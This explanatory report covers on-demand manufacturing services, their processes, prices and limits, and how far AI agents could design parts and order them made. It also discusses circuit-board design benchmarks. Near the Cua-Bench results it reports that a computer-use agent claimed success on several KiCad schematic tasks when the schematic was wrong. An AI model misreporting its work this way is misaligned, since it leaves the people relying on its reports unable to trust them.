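# On-Demand Manufacturing Services and What AI Agents Can Get Made Remotely

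## How on-demand manufacturing works and why AI agents matter to it

On-demand manufacturing services are companies that make custom parts in small quantities from design files customers upload. They cut and bend sheet metal, machine solid blocks of metal or plastic, 3D-print parts and make circuit boards. Most sell through a website, where software reads the file and gives a price within seconds, and many accept orders for a single piece. They matter to anyone judging what AI can do in the physical world, because a program that can produce a file and make a payment could in principle get an object made.

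### One order, from upload to doorstep

Suppose an engineer needs an L-shaped steel bracket with four holes to hold a motor. She draws it in a computer-aided design (CAD) program and uploads the file to SendCutSend, an American company that began selling custom sheet-metal parts in 2018. Vernon describes the rest of the process in *Manufacturing and the US Economy*. The website immediately shows her whether the company can make the part, what it will cost and when it should arrive. She pays by credit card. Software then converts her file into machine instructions, schedules the bracket's production to waste little metal or labour, and prepares the shipping label. A worker loads a steel sheet into a laser cutter and removes the cut piece. Another worker handles it for a few seconds at the bending machine. The bracket arrives a few days after she orders it.

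Vernon estimates that a part like this may take only a few minutes of human labour. A traditional workshop would need an office worker to prepare the quote, a programmer to lay out the job, an operator who may not get a good piece on the first try, and somebody to write the invoice. Vernon estimates that this extra labour adds hundreds or thousands of dollars to an order, which is tolerable for ten thousand brackets but far too much for one. Vernon is enthusiastic about the new companies and the figures are rough, but they explain why small orders used to be so hard to place, since the labour cost more than the steel.

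Circuit boards had the same problem. JLC Technology Group (2026), the parent of the Chinese board maker JLCPCB, recalls that two decades ago engineers struggled to find any factory that would take an order for a few prototypes. JLC combined many customers' boards on one large panel, which the factory processes whole and then cuts apart, so even a single board became worth making. It also moved quoting, order checking and delivery online.

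### What the customer sends and what comes back

The factory works from design files, and the type of file depends on the object. The bracket needs little more than a DXF file, which stores flat outlines. A solid part needs a three-dimensional model. A STEP file records the part's exact surfaces, while an STL file, usually used for 3D printing, approximates them with a mesh of triangles. For a circuit board, the customer sends a Gerber file for each layer of copper, protective coating and printed lettering, along with a file of the holes to drill.

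A bare board needs components to work, and many board makers will place and solder them for an extra charge. This service is called circuit-board assembly. To order it, the customer also sends a bill of materials, which lists every component with its part number and quantity, and a file giving each component's position on the board.

The service returns an instant quote, a price and delivery time that software computes from the design file. Xometry, an American company that sells machined, printed and moulded parts, describes its quoting software in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual report to the US securities regulator. The software analyses the part's geometry, material, quantity and tolerances (how far each dimension may stray from the drawing), together with records of past orders and supplier performance. These factors determine what a part costs to make, and they don't include what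 the part is for.

The customer also gets a manufacturability review, in which software or a person checks that the chosen process can make the design. At Xometry, software shows possible problems on screen before the customer pays, and engineers review the order afterwards. These reviews can catch a wall too thin to machine or a hole too close to a bend. But the factory has never seen the motor, so it can't judge whether the bracket fits.

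### Three kinds of supplier

SendCutSend and JLCPCB run their own machines and handle everything from upload to shipping. They can quote instantly because their software only has to cover one set of equipment and materials, but this also limits the sizes, materials and processes they offer. Some companies' ranges have grown. Besides circuit boards, JLC Technology Group now sells 3D prints, machined parts, sheet metal, mechanical components and board design software, so a customer could get a device's board and case from the same group. The customer still has to supply a correct design, assemble the separate parts and test the device.

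Xometry is a manufacturing marketplace that quotes and sells the job itself, then passes production to an independent workshop. For the customer, this is much like ordering directly from a manufacturer. She uploads a model, and Xometry's site suggests a process and a material, which she can change. She chooses the finish, the quantity, any threaded holes and whether she wants an inspection report, then picks economy, standard or expedited delivery and pays. Xometry assigns a workshop only after she has paid, so it carries the risk that the job will cost more than its software predicted. It also vets the workshops and monitors their quality. In return, it kept 36% of marketplace revenue as gross profit in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What Xometry (XMTR) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Byerly, 2026).

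The workshop knows little about the customer or the final product. Xometry gives each project an internal number that identifies neither. This protects customers' trade secrets, and it also means that the marketplace is better placed than the workshop to ask who is ordering and why.

Marketplaces have a slower route for work that their software handles badly. Xometry, for example, recommends a manual quote through its sales staff for production volumes, complex projects and assemblies. So a customer who wants several parts joined into one product may need to deal with people just to get a quote.

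A contract manufacturer is a factory that builds, and often assembles, another company's product under a negotiated agreement. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones for Apple, is a famous example, but most are far smaller. Such a factory can buy the components, assemble the boards, and fit boards and cables into a housing (a "box build"). It can also test each unit using the customer's written procedure and pack it for sale. This is much more than SendCutSend or Xometry offers at an instantly quoted price. The customer still has to provide a finished design and the test procedure, and decide whether the first samples are good enough. The two companies usually discuss minimum quantities, who buys the components, and who pays for defective units, rather than handling the order through an upload page. An AI agent could write much of that correspondence, but a legal person has to sign the contract.

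Some companies fit more than one of these categories. Protolabs, an American company known for fast machining and injection moulding, runs its own factories and also passes work to a network of partners, so a buyer's parts may come from either. In the third quarter of 2025, it earned $105.3 million from parts made in its own factories and $30.1 million from parts made by its partners.

### The size of the business

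JLC Technology Group, the largest of these companies by revenue and probably the one Western readers know least, began trading on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange on August 4, 2026. Shenzhen Stock Exchange's *JLC to List on SZSE* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as 10.23 billion yuan (about 1.4 billion US dollars) and its net profit as 1.31 billion yuan. TechNode's *PCB and EDA platform JLC debuts on Shenzhen exchange* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at more than 100 billion yuan on its first day of trading.

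JLC Technology Group processed over 21 million orders in 2025, or more than 57,000 a day, and had 9.5 million registered users in over 180 countries and regions by year's end. Dividing its revenue by its orders gives an average of under 500 yuan, or about 70 dollars, per order. This estimate is crude, since revenue also includes software and component sales, but the order of magnitude is surely right. People probably couldn't review 57,000 small orders a day with much care, and the company says AI drives its order verification and production scheduling.

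Xometry sells to fewer and larger customers. Its 2025 revenue was $686.6 million, up 26% on the year before, according to 3D Printing Industry's *Xometry reports record Q4 marketplace revenue and improved 2025 results*. At the end of that year, Xometry counted 4,996 active suppliers and 81,821 active buyers, meaning those who had bought something in the previous twelve months. Revenue per active buyer was about $8,000. In the third quarter of 2026, Byerly reports, revenue rose 40% from a year earlier to $252 million, active buyers reached 93,812, and the company made its first quarterly profit under standard accounting rules.

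Protolabs is smaller and growing more slowly. FinancialContent's *Proto Labs's (NYSE:PRLB) Q3 2026 sales top estimates* (2026) reported that its revenue in the same quarter rose 14% to $154.3 million, with nearly half from machining and about a third from injection moulding. SendCutSend publishes no comparable filings, but Vernon puts its annual sales at more than $100 million and its staff at about 350.

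All of this is still a small part of manufacturing. Xometry, the biggest online marketplace, estimates that the market for the processes it offers is worth about $275 billion a year. Companies tend to overestimate their own markets, but even if the true figure were half that, Xometry's sales of about $1 billion a year would be less than 1% of it. Most custom parts are still ordered elsewhere, probably from workshops that quote by hand.

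### Where AI agents come in

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as browsing the web, running code or placing orders. The model writes a request, and a program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which decides what to do next. An agent can use a manufacturing service's website as a person does, by reading pages and filling in forms. A more direct way is through an MCP server, a program that offers a service's functions to AI agents using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. An agent could send the server a design file and get a price back as data. Some manufacturers say they are preparing for such customers. Xometry has moved most of its buyers to a rebuilt site, and Byerly reports that its chief executive described the site as designed to support "AI-native workflows". The phrase could mean anything from better search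 to agents that buy parts unaided.

On-demand manufacturers turn a file and a payment into an object. An AI agent can write files, and it can place orders if it has an account and a means of payment. These companies might therefore let an agent without a body act on the physical world, and the question is how far it could get by using them.

Amazon Web Services let software companies start up without buying their own servers, and Vernon expects instant-quote manufacturers to do something similar for people who build hardware. Vernon's comparison is about startups, and it only partly applies to AI agents. An agent can immediately read and use the data a rented server returns, but somebody has to unpack the parts a factory ships.

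Designing an object, having its parts made, and having a working object in a particular place are three different achievements, though claims about AI and manufacturing often conflate them. Designing happens entirely on a computer, so an agent can do as much of it as its skill allows, but the resulting file may not describe something that works. Having the parts made requires an order that the service accepts and a payment that goes through. This shows that a factory can produce the shapes in the file, but a bracket can match its drawing perfectly and still be wrong for its purpose. Once the parts have shipped, someone must still receive them, assemble them, load any software, find the faults and install the object where it is supposed to be.

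Vernon calls the firms that turn parts into finished goods "integrators". They design products, specify the parts and organise production. Anyone who orders from SendCutSend, JLCPCB or Xometry takes on that role. A contract manufacturer will do some of the integrator's work, but the customer has to negotiate for it. Whether access to factories would give an AI system power is disputed, and the answer depends heavily on how much of the remaining work an agent could do itself or get people to do.

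A robot that JLC Technology Group promotes as a success shows the gap between getting parts made and having a working machine. One team used the group's circuit boards, machined parts and 3D prints to take a two-legged humanoid robot from concept to stable running in about 120 days. The team's hardware engineer recalled that they would revise a design in the evening and have the new prototype within two to four days. This account comes from the company's own advertising, so it presumably shows the service at its best. At four days per round, the factory could have delivered thirty successive rounds of parts during the project. The company did not break down how the four months were spent, but the factory supplied parts, and people still had to design, assemble, wire and test the robot.

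## Choosing a service: what can be ordered from a file

Most devices combine several kinds of part, each made by a different process. A customer has to pick a process for every part, then find a service that can handle the part's size, precision, material and quantity. An AI agent can do this by reading, because the companies publish most of their limits on ordinary web pages, and SendCutSend also keeps an index of its site for language models. But the advertised figures are often best cases and sometimes contradict each other, so the agent has to read them carefully.

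### Six processes

A **bare circuit board** usually starts as a stiff sheet of glass fibre and epoxy (FR-4) covered with a thin layer of copper. The factory etches away copper to leave the wiring, drills holes, plates them with metal to connect the layers, and adds a protective coating. Two copper layers are enough for a simple gadget, and JLCPCB's *Rigid PCB Capabilities* lists a maximum of 32. The company also makes boards on aluminium or copper, which carry heat away from bright LEDs, and on special laminates for radio circuits.

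JLCPCB's *Professional PCB Prototypes Free for New Users* lists five circuit boards of 100 by 100 mm, with up to four layers, from $2. But *How Much Does a PCB Board / PCB Assembly Cost?*, from the electronic components distributor LCSC, lists that price for four-layer boards only at 50 by 50 mm. An agent that relied on the first page might get a higher quote than it expected. Boards for high-frequency radio start at $47 for five.

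American production costs far more. OSH Park's *2 Layer Prototype Service* costs $5 per square inch for three copies, and orders ship within 9 to 12 days. Three copies of a 100 by 100 mm board would cost about $78, nearly forty times JLCPCB's promotional price for five.

**Circuit-board assembly.** A machine spreads solder paste onto the board's metal pads through a stencil, a thin steel sheet with matching openings. A second machine picks components off reels and sets them on the paste, and an oven melts the solder. These components sit flat on the board and are called surface-mount parts. Through-hole parts, such as many large connectors, have metal legs that pass through drilled holes.

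JLCPCB's *PCB Assembly Technical Capabilities* compares the two grades of assembly the company sells. Economic assembly covers orders of 2 to 50 boards with components on one side, and takes one to three days. Standard assembly covers up to 80,000 boards, can put components on both sides and handles smaller components, but takes at least four days.

**CNC machining.** A computer numerical control (CNC) machine cuts the part from a solid block, following paths derived from the customer's model. This is the usual way to get strong, precise metal parts in small numbers.

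Suppliers differ a lot in the part sizes and materials they offer. As of January 2025, Xometry's *Custom Online CNC Machining Services* listed parts up to about the size of a large desk, in more than 40 metals and plastics. SendCutSend machines only one aluminium alloy, in parts up to about 18 by 18 by 30 cm, according to its *Online CNC Machining services*. Both companies promise to keep metal dimensions within 0.13 mm of the design, slightly more than the thickness of a sheet of paper. Xometry will keep them within less than 0.03 mm if the customer supplies a drawing that specifies this.

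**Sheet cutting and bending.** A laser cuts most metal sheets. A jet of water and abrasive cuts carbon fibre and rubber, which heat would damage, and a spinning router bit cuts plastics and wood. According to SendCutSend's *Online Sheet Cutting Services*, the company's software picks the method based on the material and shape, so the customer doesn't need to know which is best.

A press bends a sheet by pushing it into a V-shaped groove, and errors build up with each bend. SendCutSend's *CNC Bending services* allows an error of 0.4 mm in the distance between a bend and the nearest edge, and at least that much again for every further bend. A part with four bends could be 1.5 mm off and still pass inspection, which is enough to stop screw holes from lining up.

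Ordering in quantity lowers the price per part substantially. SendCutSend's *Fast custom parts, at any scale* lists a small aluminium plate at $11.21 for one, $5.58 each for ten and $4.05 each for a hundred. A somewhat larger plate with bends, threads, inserted hardware and an anodised finish costs $56.38. SendCutSend also advertises that prices start at $39, presumably a minimum for the whole order, so a small plate bought alone may cost more than $11.21.

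**3D printing.** A printer builds the part in thin layers. Some machines harden liquid resin with light, some lay down melted plastic, and others fuse nylon or metal powder. Printing can make shapes that cutting tools can't, such as a curved channel inside a solid block. Available metals include aluminium, stainless steel, titanium and heat-resistant nickel alloys.

This freedom usually comes with lower precision. According to the *3D Printing Design Guideline* from JLC3DP, JLC's 3D-printing service, resin parts under 100 mm may be off by 0.2 mm, and nylon and most metal parts by 0.3 mm. Holes in metal parts may be off by 0.5 mm and tend to come out too small. Protolabs advertises 0.05 mm in its general comparison of services, but its *Industrial 3D Printing Services for Custom Prototypes and Production Parts* gives 0.1 mm plus 0.1% of the length as typical for well-designed parts in one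 process. It is safer to design for the looser figure.

In **injection moulding**, the factory cuts a metal mould, injects melted plastic, lets it cool and pushes the part out. Almost all the cost is in the mould, which starts at $1,495 in Protolabs' *Injection Molding Services for Custom Parts*. Protolabs has no minimum order, but a single part would cost at least $1,495. In an order of a thousand parts, the mould adds about $1.50 to each, before plastic and the set-up fee Protolabs charges for every run.

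Protolabs guarantees its cheaper prototype moulds for at least 2,000 parts and replaces its production moulds when they wear out. Complicated moulds take longer. According to Protolabs' *Quick-Turn Manufacturing Guidelines*, one-day and three-day delivery are available only for moulds that cost no more than $2,700 for ordinary plastics or $3,200 for liquid silicone rubber, and the most expensive moulds need 12 business days.

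Here is one current offer for each process, with sizes converted to millimetres. The CNC figures other than the price date from January 2025.

| Process and service | Largest part | Usual tolerance | Materials | Minimum | Production time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare circuit board, JLCPCB | 1,020 × 600 mm (two layers) | ±0.2 mm on the outline | FR-4, aluminium, copper, radio laminates | 5 at the advertised price | From 24 hours | From $2 for five |
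| Economic assembly, JLCPCB | 470 × 500 mm | Chip pins at least 0.4 mm apart | Stocked or supplied components | 2 | 1–3 days | From $8, plus components |
| CNC machining, Xometry | 2,032 × 1,219 × 610 mm | ±0.13 mm in metal, ±0.25 mm in plastic | Over 40 metals and plastics | 1 | 3 business days | From $5 at JLCPCB |
| Sheet cutting, SendCutSend | About 1,190 × 3,000 mm | ±0.13 mm by laser, ±0.23 mm by waterjet | Metals, plastics, composites, wood, rubber | 1 | 1–4 days | $11.21 for one small plate |
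| Bending, SendCutSend | About 760 × 1,120 mm before bending | ±1° for most metal bends | Nine metals and polycarbonate | 1 | Adds 1–2 days | $38.04 for one steel part, cut and bent, with hardware |
| 3D printing, JLC3DP | 780 × 780 × 530 mm | ±0.2 to 0.3 mm under 100 mm | Resins, nylons, other plastics, metals | 1 | From 2 days | From $0.30 |
| Injection moulding, Protolabs | 480 × 751 × 203 mm | ±0.08 mm, plus at least 0.2% of length | Over 100 plastics and silicones | 1 | 1–20 days | Mould from $1,495 |

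One order usually can't get the best figure in every column. SendCutSend's laser-cutting tolerance doubles for parts longer than about 30 cm, and the largest 3D-printing machines generally print plastic rather than metal. The production times don't include shipping or finishing. SendCutSend allows three to five extra days for powder coating and seven to ten for plating.

### What circuit-board assembly includes

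Assembly does more than any other service here to turn a file into something that might work. The basic price covers a stencil, machine placement of surface-mount parts, soldering, and inspection by camera and by eye. JLCPCB's *PCB Assembly Cost* lists charges for an Economic order of $8.18 for set-up, $1.53 for the stencil and $0.0016 for each soldered joint, so soldering 500 joints adds only 80 cents. Chips with joints hidden underneath also need an X-ray, at $1.64 each for the first ten.

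JLCPCB charges more to assemble boards with less common components. It keeps a few hundred common ones, called basic parts, permanently loaded on its placement machines (698 in November 2025, according to its *PCB Assembly FAQs*). Almost everything else in the catalogue is an extended part, and a worker has to load its reel by hand. On an Economic order, this now costs $3.07 for each kind of extended part, however many pieces the board needs. Loading fees for a design with twenty kinds of extended part come to about $61, several times the combined cost of set-up and soldering. An agent can avoid much of this charge by choosing basic parts where possible.

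Through-hole parts also cost extra, since people fit many of them by hand. JLCPCB charges $3.58 per order plus about 1.5 cents per joint, ten times the machine rate, and takes one more day. For a handful of boards, this is still cheaper than mailing the connectors to someone else to solder.

JLCPCB's software compares the bill of materials with the company's catalogue and proposes a match for each line. The factory fits only the parts that the software matches and the customer confirms, so a board can arrive with parts missing. The matches can also be wrong, and JLCPCB warns in its assembly terms that it takes no responsibility for unsuitable parts that its software selects. An agent could check each part number against the manufacturer's data sheet, perhaps more patiently than a person would.

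The catalogue has more than 700,000 parts in stock, but a new or specialised chip may be missing. JLCPCB's *PCBA Parts Sourcing Instruction* describes several ways to get a missing part. JLCPCB can buy it from a distributor abroad, which takes 9 to 15 days. Customers can also pay in advance for JLCPCB to restock a part that has run out, ask it to list a new one, or send in their own parts.

Supplying your own components used to be awkward from outside China. JLCPCB (2026) announced in August that customers anywhere could ship components to its Hong Kong warehouse, with JLCPCB acting as import agent. The customer declares the manufacturer, country of origin, customs code and intended application, and JLCPCB compares the declared price with the market before clearing the goods. An agent could in principle buy the components online and have the seller ship them directly to the warehouse. The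 seller's packaging could be a problem, though, because JLCPCB rejects loose parts taped to reels or bags. It also wants spares to cover losses in the machines.

For an extra charge, JLCPCB will do some software loading and circuit testing on Standard orders. Loading software costs $7.86 plus $7.86 per hour, and the customer supplies the chip model, the connections on the board, a picture of the board and the program file. A power-on test costs $15.70 plus the same hourly rate, and the customer has to write the test method. Staff decide case by case whether they can do the job. The company also solders small displays, fits spacers and pushes on jumper caps. Customers ask for these extras in an order note or a message to support, and an agent can write either.

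JLCPCB won't assemble boards made by another factory, citing quality control. A customer who wants American boards with cheap Chinese assembly therefore has to use another assembler. A customer who finds a board fault after delivery also can't simply send the boards back to have more components fitted.

### What a contract manufacturer adds

Suppose the product is an air-quality sensor with a circuit board, a battery, a small screen and a plastic case. JLCPCB could deliver the assembled board and Protolabs the case, but somebody would still have to put them together. A contract manufacturer can receive all the parts and do the box build, in which workers fasten the board into the case, plug in the battery and screen, close the lid and check that the sensor switches on. They can then label it, pack it with its charger and ship it to a shop or a buyer.

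In a "turnkey" arrangement, the factory buys all the parts, inspects them on arrival and chases late suppliers. In a "consigned" arrangement, the customer buys the parts and sends them to the factory. Turnkey suits an agent better because nobody on the customer's side has to handle stock, but the factory usually adds a margin to the price of the parts.

In return, the factory charges one-off engineering fees for preparing to build a product. It may need a frame to hold the case during assembly, a test rig that presses pins against the board, and written instructions with photographs for the workers. JLCPCB has smaller fees of this kind, such as $47.14 for a jig that holds a delicate connector in place during soldering. A rig that tests a whole product can easily cost thousands of dollars. A $5,000 rig adds $5 per sensor to an order of a thousand, but $500 per sensor to an order of ten.

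This is the main reason for minimum volumes. The factory must also take workers and a production line off another job, and an order for ten sensors may not earn enough to cover the cost of the interruption. A small local firm may build a few dozen units at a high price, while a large one may not answer an enquiry for fewer than several thousand.

The customer and the factory have to negotiate in conversation because design files leave so much out. The factory's engineer will want to know how tight the screws should be, which way the cable folds, and how deep a scratch the customer will accept on the case. The contract then has to settle who owns the test rig and who pays for leftover components if the product sells poorly. Design mistakes can also cost the customer money. *What Every PCB Buyer Should Know About Buying Assemblies*, from Altium, which makes circuit-board design software, warns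 that an assembler need not correct them for free. It puts the usual wait for a small or moderate assembly order at about three weeks, far longer than the few days JLCPCB takes.

The hardest questions for an AI agent are those an engineer would answer by picking up a sample. The agent could ask the factory for photographs and measurements, but it would be relying on the supplier's account of its own work.

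Marketplaces offer part of this service. According to Xometry's *Manufacturing on Demand*, the company can join parts, pack them in matched sets or deliver a turnkey product. The customer deals with staff instead of getting a price in seconds, as with Xometry's other complex work.

### What no upload page sells

Some items cannot be ordered, even with a perfect file and plenty of money, either because the services refuse them for legal or safety reasons or because nobody can make them this way.

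An agent that wants a powerful processor in its device will almost always have to buy a finished one. A circuit-board factory etches lines about a tenth of a millimetre wide, while the features on a modern processor are thousands of times smaller. Only a few companies can make such chips, in plants that cost tens of billions of dollars. The masks that carry each design's pattern cost many millions more, and production takes months. Chipmakers release their design rules only under confidentiality agreements, and large customers reserve capacity far ahead. Older kinds of chip are easier to order because some services put many customers' designs on one wafer, much as JLC shares its panels.

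The main obstacle to ordering certified safety-critical parts is usually approval, not shape. Protolabs holds the aerospace quality certificate AS9100D and the medical-device certificate ISO 13485, and Materialise, a Belgian 3D-printing company, prints metal parts under the European equivalent of AS9100D. These certificates cover how a factory controls its work and keeps records, not whether a particular bracket is safe to fly. An aviation regulator generally has to approve the part's design and the organisation responsible for producing it, based on tests and analysis. A customer could therefore order an exact copy of an aircraft bracket, but an airline still couldn't legally fit it. Medical implants and car brakes have their own approval systems.

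Machine size and transport limit how large a structure can be ordered in one piece. The biggest sheet at SendCutSend is about three metres long, and Protolabs Network's *Online injection molding service* offered mouldings of up to two metres in 2024. A ship's hull or a bridge has to be joined from smaller pieces, usually where it will stand or float. The customer could order many of those pieces online, but lifting, aligning and welding them is a construction project with its own crew and inspectors.

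### Which limits can change

Some of these limits on what an AI agent can order come from geometry and materials, so they should still hold next year. A spinning cutter is round, so it can't leave a perfectly square corner inside a pocket. SendCutSend's tightest inner corner has a radius of 1.6 mm. A press can't bend a sheet into a box that closes on itself. JLCPCB recommends keeping a group of joined boards within 250 by 250 mm, since larger panels tend to warp during soldering. Customer support can't waive these limits, but a designer can often get round them by splitting the part or choosing another process.

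The limit set by machine size is less fixed. According to SendCutSend's *What are your material size limits?*, the largest part the company can make depends partly on the bed size of the cutting machine. The company can buy a bigger machine, but it then has to install it, train people to run it and add the machine's capabilities to the quoting software, which costs money and takes months. SendCutSend can afford this because it recently received $110 million from investors.

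Other limits are business decisions. SendCutSend publishes two maximum sizes for each material, one for instant pricing and one for a custom quote, so its machines can cut some parts that are too large for instant pricing. It also machines only one alloy, 6061 aluminium, although a milling machine that cuts 6061 could cut many other metals. Protolabs caps the mouldings from its own factories at about 75 cm, less than half the length that its partners offered.

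Services can lift limits like these at short notice. JLC3DP began printing aluminium 6061 on November 6, 2026. JLCPCB's help page from November 2025 listed a cap of 30 boards for Economic assembly, and the cap is now 50. SendCutSend says it will soon add more materials for machining and also turning, in which the part spins against a cutting tool.

Instant quotes could plausibly extend to simple box builds, such as fitting one board into one case with four screws. JLC already makes both parts. To quote for assembling them, it would have to estimate the labour from a file and accept orders too small for most contract manufacturers, roughly as it did for bare boards two decades ago. Products with cables, seals or moving parts would be much harder to price this way, because their files rarely describe how to assemble them by hand.

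## Preparing a design that works when built

A factory copies any mistakes in a design file, so whether the finished object works depends mostly on whoever wrote the file. AI agents can now write these files for circuit boards and solid parts, but it is much less clear how often the results work. In one test of circuit-board design from spring 2026, the best agent scored under 5%. A newer model scored 69% in another, but that test measures a different stage of the job.

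### From an idea to a board file

The designer of the air-quality sensor's circuit board starts with requirements. The sensor might have to take a reading every minute, send it over Wi-Fi, run for a month on one charge and fit a case 60 mm wide. Some requirements depend on who will use the device. Jess Frazelle, a programmer who blogs as jessfraz, wanted a small display at home to show which filters need changing. In *Home Hardware, Part 1* (2026), she explains that she gave it physical buttons because her father or the cleaners might change a filter and wouldn't want to set up an app to record it. A language model could easily have suggested buttons, but only if someone had told it who might change the filters.

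The next step is the schematic, a diagram of the components and the connections between their pins. Engineers call each set of connected pins a net. To draw the schematic, the designer has to choose real components and read their data sheets, which explain what voltage each component needs, what each pin does and which small parts the component needs around it.

Language models are good at this stage. Frazelle used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to read data sheets, check stock and delivery times, and look for substitutes. For each substitute, the agent worked out what else in the circuit or software had to change, then updated every board that used the part. It also decided on its own to email display manufacturers, but it could only draft the emails, which Frazelle approved the next morning. Manufacturers in China replied almost immediately, but the best display they offered still had a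 border of about 7 mm, which was thicker than she wanted.

Each component then gets a footprint, the pattern of copper pads its legs will sit on. The designer arranges the footprints on the board (placement) and draws copper tracks between them (routing), with plated holes called vias where a track has to change layers. Placement requires an understanding of the components. The air sensor should sit near an opening in the case and away from the warm processor. The Wi-Fi antenna needs an edge of the board with no copper around it, and the capacitors that steady a chip's power supply should be within a few millimetres of its pins. The placement should also leave short, obvious paths for the tracks, because a poor arrangement can make routing impossible.

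Finally, software checks the design. An electrical rule check looks for mistakes in the schematic, such as a power pin with no supply or two outputs driving the same net. A design rule check confirms that the layout's tracks are wide enough, that copper on different nets is far enough apart, and that the copper makes every connection shown in the schematic.

Many agents do all this in KiCad, a free design program. KiCad saves its designs as text, so an agent can edit the files directly, write a program that generates them, or click through the menus as a person would. Clicking worked badly until recently. Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench*, from June 2026, tested a leading computer-use agent on 25 schematic tasks in KiCad. The agent completed four, all of them changes to a single component in an existing schematic, and failed all 16 tasks that required building a schematic from scratch. In 16 of the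 25 attempts it ran out of steps without signalling that it had finished, and in five it reported success when the schematic was wrong.

### What the rule checks miss

A board can pass both checks and still be useless, because the checks compare the design with general rules and its own schematic, not with what the device is meant to do. If the schematic connects the wrong pins, the design rule check will accept copper that connects the same wrong pins.

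Frazelle's boards had several faults of this kind. One of them, a Bluetooth sensor hub, uses an antenna with two pads. The first pad carries the signal. The second only holds the antenna in place, so it has to stay unconnected, but the design connected it to ground. Many pads on a normal board connect to ground, so a rule check would not flag this one. A second AI agent found the error by reviewing the design against the antenna's data sheet.

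The agents missed a cruder mistake. After they had reviewed the pins, routing and clearances, Frazelle looked at a rendered picture of the hub and saw that the USB and Ethernet sockets faced into the board, so nobody could have plugged in a cable. The agent corrected the sockets and wrote geometry tests that fail on the old positions. Those tests should catch the same mistake if it happens again, but somebody had to notice it first. On the other board, the maintenance display, the flat cable from the screen was too short to reach its slot, which the agent found only when she asked how the screen connected.

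Errors can also arise between one program and the next. A hobbyist used Anthropic's Claude Code to design an adapter for an Arduino, a small hobby computer. The boards he received had no manufacturing defects, but every signal was in the wrong place because two parts of the design process numbered a connector's pins differently. On another of his boards, the program that exported the Gerber files left incomplete gaps around some pins, which connected all 24 shared data and address lines to ground. The gaps had looked correct in the design program.

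Other failures come from physics. On a schematic, a wire carries a signal perfectly. A real copper track has inductance and capacitance, and at high frequencies these determine how much of a signal gets through. Engineers describe a track by its characteristic impedance, approximately

Z = √(L/C)

where L is the track's inductance and C its capacitance to ground, each per unit of length. A wider track has more capacitance and therefore a lower impedance, and so does one that runs closer to the ground layer. Radio circuits usually need 50 ohms. A signal that passes from a 50-ohm track into one of another impedance partly bounces back, and the reflected share of its power is ((Z − 50)/(Z + 50))². For a 42-ohm section this is less than 1%, but a badly wrong track can cost noticeable range.

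In *Home Hardware, Part 2* (2026), Frazelle describes a heated argument with a friend about this calculation for her antenna track. Her agent proposed a width of about 0.18 mm, and the friend's calculator gave 0.34 mm. The correct width depends on the thickness of the insulation between the track and the ground layer beneath it. JLCPCB's calculator gives a width of 0.1778 mm for 0.1164 mm of insulation, and 0.3203 mm for 0.2064 mm. The agent was right, and Frazelle and her friend had misread KiCad's coloured layers and thought the nearest ground was deeper in the board. Either width is easy to manufacture, so an ordinary design rule check would have accepted both.

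Current also has to flow back to its source, and at high frequencies it returns through the ground copper directly beneath the track. If a slot in the ground layer forces the current to detour, the resulting loop acts as an antenna and can disturb nearby circuits. Specialised software can calculate these effects, but the designer has to know which tracks matter and what limits to set.

### The GPT-6 Astra demonstration

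OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 4, 2026, with a video of the model laying out a circuit board in KiCad. The model started from a finished schematic, then placed the components and routed the copper. The run took 2 minutes and 54 seconds, condensed to 15 seconds in the video, and OpenAI called the result manufacturable. Three months earlier, Snorkel AI's agent had failed to build even one schematic by clicking, though that was a different task.

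Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) is the most detailed critique of the video. Quilter sells its own AI layout software, so it has an interest in finding fault, but the article acknowledges that the video is the strongest demonstration any lab has given of a model operating electronics software. Its main complaint is that the video shows connected pins but nothing about how the board would behave. OpenAI published no circuit board benchmark with the video.

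Software has connected pins automatically for half a century. Early "autorouters" used an algorithm that C. Y. Lee of Bell Labs published in 1961. It divides the board into small squares and numbers the free ones outward from the starting pin until it reaches the target. It then follows the numbers back down to find a shortest path. This reliably joins two pins if a path exists. But each new track can block later ones, and the algorithm can't move a badly placed component out of the way. Engineers learned to distrust boards that an autorouter reported as 100% complete.

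Astra also placed the components, which traditional autorouters don't do. According to Quilter, Astra still followed the conventional order of placing everything before routing, although the only real way to judge a placement is to try routing it. Quilter also argues that models have had little chance to learn good layout because companies keep professional boards secret. The public examples are mostly hobby projects, and hardly any show a faulty board alongside its correction.

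An agent doesn't need to know the physics by heart, since it can call a simulator just as it runs Python to do arithmetic. Quilter accepts this but expects models to struggle to turn the simulator's numbers into better geometry. It cites GeoGramBench, where all 19 models tested scored below 50% on the hardest geometry problems. That benchmark appeared at a conference in spring 2026, so the models it tested are probably more than a year old, and the argument looks weaker with each new generation. A stronger objection is that one successful video doesn't show how many attempts failed.

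### EDA Bench: whole boards, graded by simulation

*EDA Bench* (2026), an anonymous submission, tests how often agents get a whole board right. Each of its 35 tasks is based on a real open-hardware project. The easiest are small adapters, such as one that brings the contacts of a USB-C socket out to separate pins. The hardest include a large baseboard for Nvidia's Jetson Orin computer. The agent gets a written description, KiCad, a circuit simulator and, in the main runs, access to the web. It has to produce a complete project with a routed board, without receiving the original design files.

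A program then grades the board by its behavior at its external connectors. It reads the copper shapes from the file, matches the connectors to those the task requires, applies simulated signals to them, and measures the output. The agent can choose different components or a different layout as long as that behavior is correct.

Each board earns partial credit for the connections and functions it gets right. The program then caps the score if it finds a serious fault, such as a short circuit, swapped connector pins or a missing chip. The overall result is a weighted average,

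S = Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ

where sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is a weight that rises from 1 for very easy tasks to 5 for extreme ones.

In preliminary tests of the grader, all 35 original boards, designed by people, scored 1.0. Deliberately broken versions, such as boards with the active chips removed, scored 0.15 at most. Renaming a connector on the USB-C board didn't change its score, and a reasonable change in track width left the score at 0.85 or more. The tasks are therefore possible, and the grader can tell good boards from some kinds of bad ones.

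AI agents did very badly. These are the May 2026 runs with web access. The last column is the total credit divided by the number of projects the grader could read.

| Model and reasoning effort | Overall score | Gradable projects, of 35 | Average credit per gradable board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, low | 1.24% | 31 | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2.79% | 35 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 2.93% | 11 | 7.3% |
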